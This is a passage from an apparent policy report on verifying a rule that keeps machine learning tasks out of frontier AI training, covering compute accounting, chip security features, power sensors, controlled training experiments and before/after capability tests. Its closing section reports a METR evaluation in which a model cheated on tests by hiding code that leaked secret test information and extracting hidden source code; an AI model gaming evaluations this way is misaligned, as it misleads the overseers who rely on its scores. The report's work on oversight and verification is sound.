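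The developer could also account for the gap by declaring work it never did. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it skipped in practice. An assessor therefore has to check a random sample of the declared work by re-executing training and rerunning some of the inputs from customer requests. Baker and colleagues also suggest searching for near-duplicate jobs, but they think padded code would be harder to catch.

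An exclusion rule also requires the regulator to check what the declared work was for, because generating rollouts uses the same kind of calculation as answering customers or testing a model. The rule allows testing on machine learning tasks, so a developer could record rollouts on those tasks as tests, then train the model to imitate them in a short undeclared run. Only the computation for that run would be missing from the accounts.

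Receipts could expose this if they included hashes of the training data. The assessor could then trace the saved rollouts from the test to the training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might prove it avoided a type of data by showing that all its training data came from known, audited datasets. For agentic reinforcement learning, that would mean auditing the tasks and linking every rollout to an audited task.

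### The six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four jobs: establishing that work was declared accurately, that it follows the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They identify six largely independent layers of evidence, drawing on the research literature and interviews with 18 experts. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs, and a regulator could combine several in case one fails.

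| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips may have flaws or untrustworthy makers |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Analysing the samples is an unsolved problem |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, combined with re-execution | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
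| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spying on people, computers and communications | Others can't easily check it |

FlexHEGs belong mainly to the network-tap layer, because a separate device monitors what passes in and out of the chip. Security features inside the chip could leave the smallest margin of error, since they record the work directly, while sensors measure only its side effects.

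The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology, but they work best against large projects. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. A side run on a few thousand machine learning tasks might need only a handful of people, leaving far fewer potential whistleblowers.

### What exists and what remains to be built

Nvidia and other chip companies already sell some of the technology. Their Confidential Computing features keep data encrypted and confirm which program processed it. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited open-source system for certificates that link a model to the code and data used to make it.

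These features were built to protect customers' data, and Baker and colleagues doubt they would withstand a government determined to cheat. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related security hardware. A receipt system would also have to stop a developer from switching the features off or disguising training data as something else.

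Sensors are still at the research stage. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility that secretly replaces inference, the running of a finished model, with training. In the paper's model, training produces a regular rhythm in the power readings, while inference does not. But filtering out the frequencies around that rhythm would remove the signal. Agentic reinforcement learning may be harder to spot than ordinary training because it mixes updates with a lot of inference.

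*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses data from current sensors on an Nvidia H200 chip. A related dataset includes training hidden inside work declared as serving users, the kind of deception a regulator would need to detect. But a developer with tens of thousands of chips has many more ways to arrange its work than a single chip allows.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can accurately separate AI training from other work in cloud data centres that cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their training. Even a perfect version would be too coarse to verify that a developer left out machine learning tasks, because it would identify training but not which tasks the training included.

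The guarantee processor and its enclosure are still designs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding the processor to future AI chips, as a separate small chip or as part of another chip. A network tap on the fastest connections would fill a one-terabyte drive in a fraction of a second, so it could store only samples. Researchers would then have to work out how to confirm from those samples that the chips ran only the declared code.

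Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that strong physical security and sophisticated verification methods could take several years to develop. They suggest starting with existing Confidential Computing and modified network cards, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes first, then having leading security experts attack the system, and leaving manufacturing until last.

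Funding was small when they wrote. They report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and a 2025 announcement of funding for hardware mechanisms more broadly, expected to total $2 million to $10 million. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports.

American policy was still at the proposal stage in August 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) includes faster development of verification technology among seven areas for government action. It also describes two bills introduced that summer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about certain internal models. A regulator could use these summaries and reports to decide where to look,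 but they would not account for a developer's chips.

### Whether the method is fine enough

How useful compute accounting is for enforcing an exclusion rule depends on how much computing the forbidden training needs. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rough guess of $10 to $1,000 of computing to train on one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter on the post thought this was 10 to 100 times too low and suggested around 10,000 rollouts per task.

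The table applies these guesses to 5,000 hidden tasks. It compares the cost with a $1 billion computing budget and with the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

| Guess | Cost per task | Cost of 5,000 tasks | Share of $1 billion | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10 to $1,000 | $50,000 to $5 million | 0.005% to 0.5% | 0.0003% to 0.03% |
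| 10 times higher | $100 to $10,000 | $500,000 to $50 million | 0.05% to 5% | 0.003% to 0.3% |
| 100 times higher | $1,000 to $100,000 | $5 million to $500 million | 0.5% to 50% | 0.03% to 2.6% |

These figures are guesses, and they are for software tasks rather than machine learning tasks. The estimate of about $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain cite would put the total at $12 million, or 1.2% of the smaller budget. The unexplained 1% in the example above would almost cover that, and it would more than cover the hidden run at Redwood's original figures.

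Sensors would struggle to reduce the gap to 1%, because chips rarely run at full speed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves on useful work. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. One of their methods converts declared work into chip-hours like this:

chip-hours explained = declared calculations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilisation)

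Suppose the declared reinforcement learning would take 27 million chip-hours at top speed. At 30% utilisation, it would take 90 million, which matches the total in the accounts. But if the developer achieved 33%, the work took only about 82 million, which would leave about 8 million chip-hours, worth about $16 million, for undeclared training. Utilisation may be particularly hard to predict in agentic training because the model often has to wait for its tools.

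Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume high utilisation and help honest developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. The verifier could also check whether each chip's power use matches its declared work. These measures would reduce the error, but Baker and colleagues still expect sensors and network taps to suit rules that allow a small share of undeclared computing.

Their scheme is meant for thousands of advanced chips working for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips running for two months would cost about $6 million, while 5,000 hidden tasks at $1,000 each would cost $5 million. "No machine learning tasks" is also a rule about 100% of a frontier model's training data, which they say may be outside their scope, although a rule about 90% is within it.

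Accounting with a 1% error could therefore rule out a secret $100 million training run at this developer, but not a secret collection of machine learning tasks that use little compute. Receipts from secure chips might be precise enough because they would record the work itself, but they would have to cover nearly every chip.

### Accelerators inside the environment

Machine learning tasks may be easier to recognize by how they use computing power than by how much they use in total. In an ordinary software task, the model being trained runs on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics chips, that speed up AI calculations, but the code it writes can usually run on ordinary processors. If the task is to train another model, the environment may need its own accelerators. The agent may also have to wait minutes or hours for an experiment to finish before it can take the next step.

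An assessor could look for signs of machine learning tasks in the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs. Containers used in reinforcement learning on these tasks would request accelerators, run many short training jobs and discard most of the resulting models. The rollouts would have long gaps between a command and its output. This pattern is an inference from how machine learning tasks work, and someone would have to test how well it distinguishes them from other tasks.

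The amount of extra computing depends on how many accelerators each attempt uses and for how long. If each of 100 attempts uses one accelerator for half an hour, a task takes 50 chip-hours and costs $100 at the price above. Five thousand such tasks would cost $500,000, or 0.05% of the $1 billion budget. If each attempt uses eight accelerators for four hours, the cost rises to $6,400 per task and $32 million in total, or 3.2% of the budget. Both totals exclude the cost of running and updating the agent itself.

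But a developer could avoid the trace in several ways:

- It could use small models. A Kaggle-style task with a few thousand rows of data may need only seconds of training on an ordinary processor.
- It could run the experiments on ordinary processors in another data centre, where the accounting system doesn't count them.
- It could simulate the results. The developer runs a set of experiments once and stores the outcomes. When the agent chooses a learning rate (the size of each training update), the environment looks up the stored accuracy and returns it immediately.

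Tasks that ask the agent to read papers and plan an experiment would leave no such trace either.

Permitted work can also look suspicious. Physics simulations and video rendering use graphics chips, a language model acting as a grader needs accelerators, and the developer's own researchers run many short training experiments. An accelerator attached to an environment is therefore a good reason to read the task, but it doesn't prove a violation.

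### Rented and foreign chips

A developer that expects a regulator to count its chips could rent other chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3,400 chips for a month. The developer could split the rental among several cloud companies or use a subsidiary abroad.

The regulator would need records from the cloud companies to check against the developer's accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as a precedent the identity checks on foreign cloud customers under a US executive order that has since been revoked. Identity checks would help only if they revealed who was really paying. The same paper reports that software recognises training less accurately when a customer spreads it across providers.

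Baker and colleagues propose addressing undeclared chips by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They also suggest using export controls to keep advanced chips in cooperative countries, and requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. A company that failed to report a violation might then share the blame. Existing chips would be particularly difficult because the regulator would have to trace their owners and locations after the fact.

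Receipts for the finished model offer some protection even if the regulator misses the rented chips. If the developer trained the model elsewhere and brought the weights back, the chain of receipts would have a gap. FlexHEGs could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. The developer might instead generate machine learning rollouts abroad and import them as data, but the rollouts would have to appear in the receipts for the training that used them. A separate model that never returned to the accounted chips would leave no gap in the receipts.

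### Cost and confidentiality

Replacing chips whose security is flawed would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing the chips of the developer with 57,000 would cost about $1.7 billion, more than its annual computing budget in the example.

The usual reply is that a regulator can add devices to existing chips instead. One sensor per server rack would cost less than one per chip but leave a larger margin of error. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing records of customers' requests would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. Petrie and colleagues expect companies to want some of the same hardware to protect their models from theft.

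A regulator could reduce its checks further by covering only the chips used for development. Baker and colleagues suggest that some chips could be restricted to small groups that are impractical for large training runs. This approach works poorly for a rule that excludes machine learning tasks, because the restricted chips could still generate rollouts on those tasks.

Developers would also object that full receipts expose their model weights, data and code. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of computers that the two sides secure together. The verifier controls the machines to make sure the tests are genuine, and the developer controls what information leaves the cluster, which could be as little as a "pass" or "fail" result.

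That works well for adding up chip-hours, but someone still has to read the tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors whose memory the two sides could erase after the inspection, but they say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

A further objection is that governments could abuse hardware that monitors or disables AI chips, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for abuse would be significant in a global system. They reply that flexHEGs don't have to enforce rules, and that changes to any rules the devices do enforce could require approval from several states. An exclusion rule needs only the version that issues receipts, so a regulator could leave out the power to switch chips off.

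## Controlled experiments on what machine learning tasks add

A developer could hide a few thousand machine learning tasks within the margin of error of its records of computing use. How much that matters depends on how much those tasks would improve the model at AI research. If they add very little, a test of the finished model could not reveal them. Researchers have trained several small models on machine learning tasks, and most of the models improved. But these studies mainly compare the trained models with versions that had no such training, rather than with versions trained on other tasks.

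### Training on one task at a time

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tested whether a small model that practises a task can beat a much larger one that doesn't. The small model was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They chose 12 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench in which the untrained model could already produce an entry in the right format. They trained a separate copy of the model on each competition until its score stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight A100 graphics chips. At $2 per chip-hour, each task would cost between $380 and $1,150.

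The untrained models worked inside AIDE, a program that has a model write many solutions, arranges them in a tree and keeps the best. The table gives the best scores in five of the competitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model in 2024.

| Competition | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf classification (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.436 |
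| Finding the emotional phrase in a tweet | 0.027 | 0.596 | 0.448 |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | 0.589 | 0.663 | 0.627 |
| Scoring essays | 0.331 | 0.746 | 0.794 |
| Matching phrases from patents | 0.065 | 0.527 | 0.805 |

Training improved the small model's score in all 12 competitions. The trained model beat Claude in nine, including one where Claude produced no valid entry, and its scores were on average 22% better than Claude's. Yang and colleagues also report that it beat every larger model in eight competitions, although their table of scores supports only seven.

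They had to change the usual training method in two ways. The solutions take very different amounts of time to run, and the system updates the model whenever enough of them have finished. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that runs for 10 seconds and one that runs for 100 seconds. In the same period, the system finishes ten times as many of the fast programs, so they have ten times as much influence on the weights. Without a correction, the model settled on a pizza solution that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each update by the program's running time, Δ*t*:

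influence = (probability × *T* ÷ Δ*t*) × Δ*t* × advantage = probability × *T* × advantage

*T* is the length of the training period, and the advantage is the attempt's score minus the expected score. The running time cancels out. This correction improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average.

The other change gives partial credit, so a program that fails while saving its results earns more than one that can't load the data. A frozen copy of the original model inserts print statements into each program to report when each stage is complete. A complete failure earns −10, and each of seven possible messages adds 0.1. A valid entry earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1, so the model gains far more from a working solution than from collecting messages. Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22%.

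Yang and colleagues also describe a run in which the model stopped using machine learning. In the tweet competition, it instead wrote a program that searched for the phrase that scored highest on a text-similarity formula. An inspector who saw only that program might not realise that it came from a machine learning task.

These results can't show whether the model became better at machine learning in general, because each copy was tested on the competition it had trained on, and the same grader supplied the reward and the final score. A copy that trained for two days on leaf classification, for example, may have improved only at that task. The preprint, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), defers generalisation to new tasks to future research.

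### Gains on unseen tasks

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine machine learning tasks, using eight A100 chips, and tested it on ten new ones. The model first learned to imitate 10,000 rollouts from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. It then practised single steps from saved points in those rollouts, which takes much less time than completing whole attempts. Each test task was to improve a starting program for an MLE-bench competition.

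It improved the starting scores by 16% on average, compared with about 1.6% for the original model. Two competitions, one about whales and one about denoising, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total gain, and the median gain was below 2%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of tasks in the reinforcement learning. The average gain on unseen competitions was about 0% with zero tasks, 3% with three, 6% with six and 16% with nine. This is the best available indication of how the effect grows with the number of excluded tasks. But even the model with zero tasks had already imitated rollouts from machine learning tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer leaves them out entirely.

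Training did not always improve results on new tasks. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and started training from the ordinary chat version of the model, the trained model improved the programs by 13% on the tasks it had trained on but made them 12% worse on the new ones.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used many more tasks. Language models adapted 60 MLE-bench competitions to new subjects and generated small datasets of 50 to 200 examples, which produced 848 training tasks. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters for 100 steps each. They then tested each model on 22 unseen competitions and counted those in which its result would have earned a Kaggle medal. ReAct, AIDE and AIRA are agent programs, which run the model and carry out its commands.

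| Model | Agent program | Medals before training | Medals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

Training helped in six of the seven comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but each result depends on very few competitions. In the case most favorable to training, the two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model differed in only three competitions under ReAct, and the trained version won all three. If both versions had been equally likely to win each one, that would still have happened one time in eight.

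The choice of agent program can matter as much as the training. Switching from ReAct to AIDE gave the untrained 14-billion model two more medals, while training gave it one more under either program. Zhou and colleagues also tested the 30-billion model on 62 competitions from *MLE-Dojo* (2025), an interactive environment for machine learning agents. Training raised its score against human competitors from 29.1 to 38.6 under one program, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 under AIDE. The effect of the agent program makes it hard to compare results across studies. *AceGRPO* (2026) reports a medal rate of 51.5% for its 30-billion model on the same benchmark of 22 competitions. That is nearly twice the best rate in the table for a model of that size, but the difference may not come from the training tasks.

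Imitation can also improve performance on new tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* trained Qwen3 models on about 17,000 successful or high-scoring rollouts that GPT-5 had produced on 555 generated tasks. The Qwen3 models' scores on MLGym, a separate benchmark of machine learning research tasks, rose by 5.7% to 9.1%. But Yang and colleagues' small model barely improved when it was trained to imitate its own best attempts at the pizza competition. A rule that covered only reinforcement learning would therefore leave a useful loophole, at least for developers that have a stronger model to copy.

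### Cheaper training on the same tasks

Newer methods reduce the computing that machine learning tasks need, which makes hidden training harder to find in a developer's accounts. Zhou and colleagues' small datasets cut the average running time of a solution from 196 seconds to 14. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) avoid running most solutions. A language model predicts each solution's score, and the system runs only about 10% of the groups of attempts, using the results to correct the predictions. The paper reports that training became three to four times faster and that agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters beat open models with 48 and 120 billion on unseen benchmarks. A regulator looking for accelerators attached to training environments would find much less activity if a developer used this method.

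Better methods can also get more out of the same tasks. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a charge for time from each reward:

adjusted reward = reward − (rate × running time)

The rate is the estimated reward per second of the model's best approach. At a rate of 0.0005, a solution that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds gets 0.75, while one that scores 0.84 in 300 seconds gets 0.69. With Qwen3.5-4B and the same amount of time, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% on MLE-bench. Both versions trained on machine learning tasks, so the result doesn't show the effect of leaving those tasks out, but it does mean that a regulator can't assume a fixed benefit per excluded task.

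### Whether other practice would do as well

None of these studies appears to train matched models with and without machine learning tasks. They also do not measure how much reinforcement learning on ordinary software, mathematics or command-line tasks raises scores on machine learning benchmarks. Agents learn general habits from almost any such training, such as recovering from errors and submitting work in the right format. Researchers who compare a trained model with an untrained one therefore attribute the whole effect of these habits to the machine learning tasks.

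Zhou and colleagues found that, under ReAct, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's valid entries from 15 to 22 and its medals from three to six. At its old rate of one medal per five valid entries, 22 entries would have produced 4.4 medals, so more reliable submission could explain roughly 1.4 of the three extra medals. Ordinary software practice might teach reliable submission equally well. But the 8-billion-parameter model won two more medals after training even though its valid entries fell from 15 to 14, so it must have learned something else or been lucky.

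Training on one kind of task can improve performance on quite different ones. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks from games drawn with text characters. The trained model scored 63.5% on unseen reasoning problems, higher than the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. This shows that transfer is hard to predict from how similar two kinds of task look. But the reasoning problems are not machine learning tasks, so the result doesn't show what training on machine learning tasks adds.

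Testing commercial models doesn't settle the question either. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won seven medals under ReAct, while the untrained Qwen models won three or four. General practice may have been enough to produce that skill, but outsiders can't tell without knowing which tasks Anthropic trained the model on.

### The missing experiment

To find out what the excluded tasks add, researchers would need to train several versions of one model. They should start from a checkpoint with a known history, because if its developer had already used machine learning tasks, every version would inherit the skill. The versions could be:

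- Full mix: 10,000 tasks, of which 500 are machine learning tasks.
- Replacement mix: the same tasks, except that an ordinary software task replaces each of the 500. Each replacement should have a similar pass rate at the start and rollouts of similar length, so that the model has as much to learn from it.
- Replacement mix with equal computing: the same replacements, plus enough extra permitted tasks to use up any computing they save.

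The last version is necessary because machine learning tasks often include slow experiments. If researchers only swapped the tasks one for one, the full mix might do better because it used more computing. A developer that followed an exclusion rule would also probably use the computing it saved for other training.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs on identical tasks can produce models of different skill. The researchers would test every model on unseen competitions and on longer research problems such as those in RE-Bench, using more than one agent program. They should also test the models on ordinary programming to see what else the replacement changes.

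They could then calculate two numbers for each comparison:

added skill = score with full mix − score with replacement mix

transfer share = (score with replacement mix − starting score) ÷ (score with full mix − starting score)

The number of runs these experiments need depends on the added skill, *d*, and the standard deviation between seeds, *s*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 16*s*² ÷ *d*² runs. The table shows two invented outcomes, with *s* set at 4 points.

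| | Strong transfer | Weak transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 20% | 20% |
| Score with replacement mix | 32% | 23% |
| Score with full mix | 35% | 35% |
| Added skill | 3 points | 12 points |
| Transfer share | 80% | 20% |
| Runs needed per version | About 28 | About 2 |

Even with weak transfer, researchers should do at least five runs per version, because two are too few to estimate the variation between seeds.

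Repeating the experiment with 50 and 5,000 machine learning tasks would be worthwhile. In the earlier inspection example, inspectors could find no forbidden tasks in a sample of 3,000 even if the full collection of 50,000 contained about 50. That sample is large enough if 50 machine learning tasks add no measurable skill, but inspectors need to read more if they add a lot. Another version of the experiment could also leave out borderline tasks, such as writing fast programs for graphics chips, to test whether a broader rule would achieve more.

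### What each outcome would mean for the rule

If skills transfer strongly from other tasks, a developer can keep every machine learning task out of training and still produce a model that is good at AI research. The rule would place little burden on industry and safety researchers, but it would also do little to slow the automation of AI research. A breach would be hard to detect from test scores, because a three-point gain could easily come from a different random seed. A regulator that wanted to limit skill at AI research would then do better to limit that skill directly than to restrict training tasks.

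If transfer is weak, the rule limits a model's skill much more. A developer that secretly trains on the forbidden tasks gets a noticeably better model, so capability tests would have a reasonable chance of exposing the cheating. But the developer would also have more to gain by cheating, and the rule would do more harm to safety researchers who need a capable assistant.

The effect of machine learning tasks may also differ between skills. Training on ordinary programming might teach a model to fix a broken training script but not to decide which experiment to run next. An exclusion rule would then delay choosing experiments much more than fixing scripts, and a single average score could hide the difference.

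### From small models to frontier ones

The models trained in these studies have 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the effect could be smaller or larger in a frontier model. It could be smaller because the small models had basic faults to correct. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to submit a valid entry in seven of 22 competitions before training, and a frontier model would have less to gain from learning to submit valid entries. The effect could be larger because a stronger model can attempt work that teaches it more. Yang and colleagues limited their model's answers to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a short script but not for a long research project.

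Yang and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger and better models. Zhou and colleagues' results neither support nor contradict this, since the gains under ReAct were two, one and three medals as model size increased. Most of the tests are Kaggle competitions, which provide the problem, the data and the measure of success, while AI researchers have to make many of those choices themselves.

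Only a frontier developer could run the experiment with its own models and training tasks. It could start with a smaller model from the same family, then repeat the comparison at two or three sizes to see whether the added skill grows with model size. An embedded evaluator should choose the replacement tasks and the tests. A developer that opposed the rule would benefit from a finding of strong transfer, and could make that finding more likely by picking replacements that closely resemble machine learning.

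## Capability tests before and after training

An outside assessor can compare the checkpoints from just before and just after agentic reinforcement learning. If the developer trained on machine learning tasks, the later checkpoint should have improved more on them than on other work. The assessor doesn't need to see any training data, and an ordinary training run produces both checkpoints, whereas controlled experiments need specially trained models.

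### Comparing two gains

The assessor needs a set of machine learning tasks, such as those in MLE-bench, and a control set that the exclusion rule clearly allows, such as software repairs. Both checkpoints attempt both sets, and the assessor calculates:

excess gain = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*M* is the machine learning score, *C* is the control score, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training. The control gain represents what agentic training teaches in general, such as recovering from errors. Subtracting it from the machine learning gain should leave the improvement specific to machine learning. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

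Suppose each set has 75 tasks, the number in MLE-bench, and that *M* rises from 30% to 48% and *C* from 40% to 52%. The excess gain is (48 − 30) − (52 − 40), or 6 percentage points.

The two sets should be similar in difficulty. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of MLE-bench's tasks in under two hours, while 38 would take two to ten hours and 15 longer. The control tasks should have a similar spread, and the starting scores should be close. If *C* had instead risen from 80% to 92%, the excess gain would still be 6 points. But the model would have eliminated 60% of its failures on the control tasks and only 26% on the machine learning tasks, so it would be hard to say which skill had improved more.

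Apollo Research says an outside evaluator can test checkpoints either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by testing them directly through an interface. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can then follow up on odd results. In its terms for Apollo's pilot, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI promises the tools and computing for independent tests. With either method, the evaluator should confirm that the checkpoints match the developer's earlier commitments, so that nobody can substitute other models.

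### Why an excess of 6 points shows nothing

Each score depends partly on which tasks the assessor chose and partly on luck in the model's attempts. If the four scores are independent and each comes from *n* tasks with one attempt per task, the standard error of the excess gain is:

√[(*M*₀(1 − *M*₀) + *M*₁(1 − *M*₁) + *C*₀(1 − *C*₀) + *C*₁(1 − *C*₁)) ÷ *n*]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.949 ÷ 75), or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −16 to 28 points, so the result is compatible with a large extra improvement in machine learning or with none.

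One way to make the test more precise is pairing, in which the assessor gives both checkpoints the same tasks and compares the results task by task. This largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose that 22% of the machine learning tasks change from failure to success and 4% change the other way, compared with 18% and 6% of the control tasks. The scores are the same as before, but the standard error falls to about 8 points.

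Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that the noise in answers is typically larger in paired comparisons. If the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, eight attempts per task reduce the standard error to about 4 points. Even unlimited attempts could not reduce it below 3.3, because 75 tasks are only a sample of machine learning work. The assessor would need more tasks to reduce it further.

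| Tasks in each set | Attempts per task | Paired by task | Standard error | 95% interval for an excess of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | No | 11.3 points | −16 to 28 |
| 75 | 1 | Yes | 7.8 points | −9 to 21 |
| 75 | 8 | Yes | 4.1 points | −2 to 14 |
| 300 | 8 | Yes | 2.1 points | 2 to 10 |

The assessor can distinguish an excess of 6 points from zero only with the last design. Without pairing or repeated attempts, the assessor would need about 2,250 tasks in each set to reach the same precision.

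Such a large test is expensive. MLE-bench allows 24 hours per attempt, so 300 tasks with eight attempts by each of the two checkpoints could take 115,200 hours. At one chip per attempt and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $230,000, not counting the control tasks or the computing used to run the tested model. Good tasks are also scarce. Engineers screened 586 competitions by hand to find the 75 in MLE-bench. The assessor could write four versions of each task to reach 300, but the versions would not be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by treating all the paraphrases of a question as one unit when it calculates the error.

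Published tests are usually much smaller. *Praxist* (2026) ran each version of its agent once through the 75 tasks and states that the results give no estimate of variance. Some noise remains even after averaging many attempts. *TGRL* (2026) averaged 16 attempts per problem on mathematics tests with 30 or 40 problems, and the averages still typically varied by 1 to 4 points between random seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error in the last row were twice the 2.1 points shown, the excess of 6 points would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

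Percentile rank among human competitors is a better measure than medals for comparing checkpoints. Small differences near a medal threshold can decide an MLE-bench result. In one competition described in *MLE-World* (2026), 150 teams had perfect scores, so an entry that scored 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal. On the 17 tasks in that study, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), but its average percentile was 10.4 points lower. On nine of the tasks, no agent ever won a medal, so a medal count would miss any improvement on them.

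### Innocent causes of an excess gain

Even a precise measurement of the excess gain wouldn't show where the improvement came from. Training on the permitted tasks may have improved the model's machine learning skills through transfer, which only controlled experiments can measure.

Another possible cause is machine learning text in pretraining. Subtracting *M*₀ removes the skill the earlier checkpoint could already use, but not the knowledge it couldn't yet apply. Pretraining may include thousands of Kaggle solutions and still leave a model unable to work through a long task. Ordinary agentic training could then teach it to persist and apply that knowledge. If the model had more unused knowledge of machine learning than of the control subjects, *M* would rise more than *C* without any forbidden training. Testing on unpublished competitions would at least prevent the model from reusing memorised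 solutions.

Both checkpoints have to run in the same agent program, since the choice of program alone can change the score. Some programs also carry over experience from earlier tasks. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, which its developers warmed up on 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts new tools and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the changes that justify testing a model again.

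Both checkpoints also need the same time limit and counting rule. The system in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won a medal on 35 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks after four hours, and on 54 by the end. The 54 includes every task on which at least one of three runs won a medal. This rule can raise a score considerably. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three tries on about 66% of tasks.

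The earlier checkpoint is also easy to underestimate. Before agentic training, a model may understand a task but call its tools incorrectly or save its answer in the wrong format. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better instructions, worked examples or a little extra training. If poor elicitation lowers both starting scores equally, the error cancels out. But machine learning tasks often have more steps and stricter submission rules, so it may lower *M*₀ more than *C*₀. In the example, better elicitation might raise *M*₀ from 30% to 38% and *C*₀ from 40% to 42%. The excess gain would then be (48 − 38) − (52 − 42), or zero.

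An assessor could prepare the earlier checkpoint by briefly training it on permitted tasks that teach the tool format. Too much of this training would add new skill rather than reveal skill the checkpoint already has. The developer would also benefit from a high *M*₀, because it makes the excess gain smaller. The two sides should therefore agree on the amount of training before anyone sees the scores.

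### Cheating and test recognition

A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on one decision by the evaluator (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

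| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

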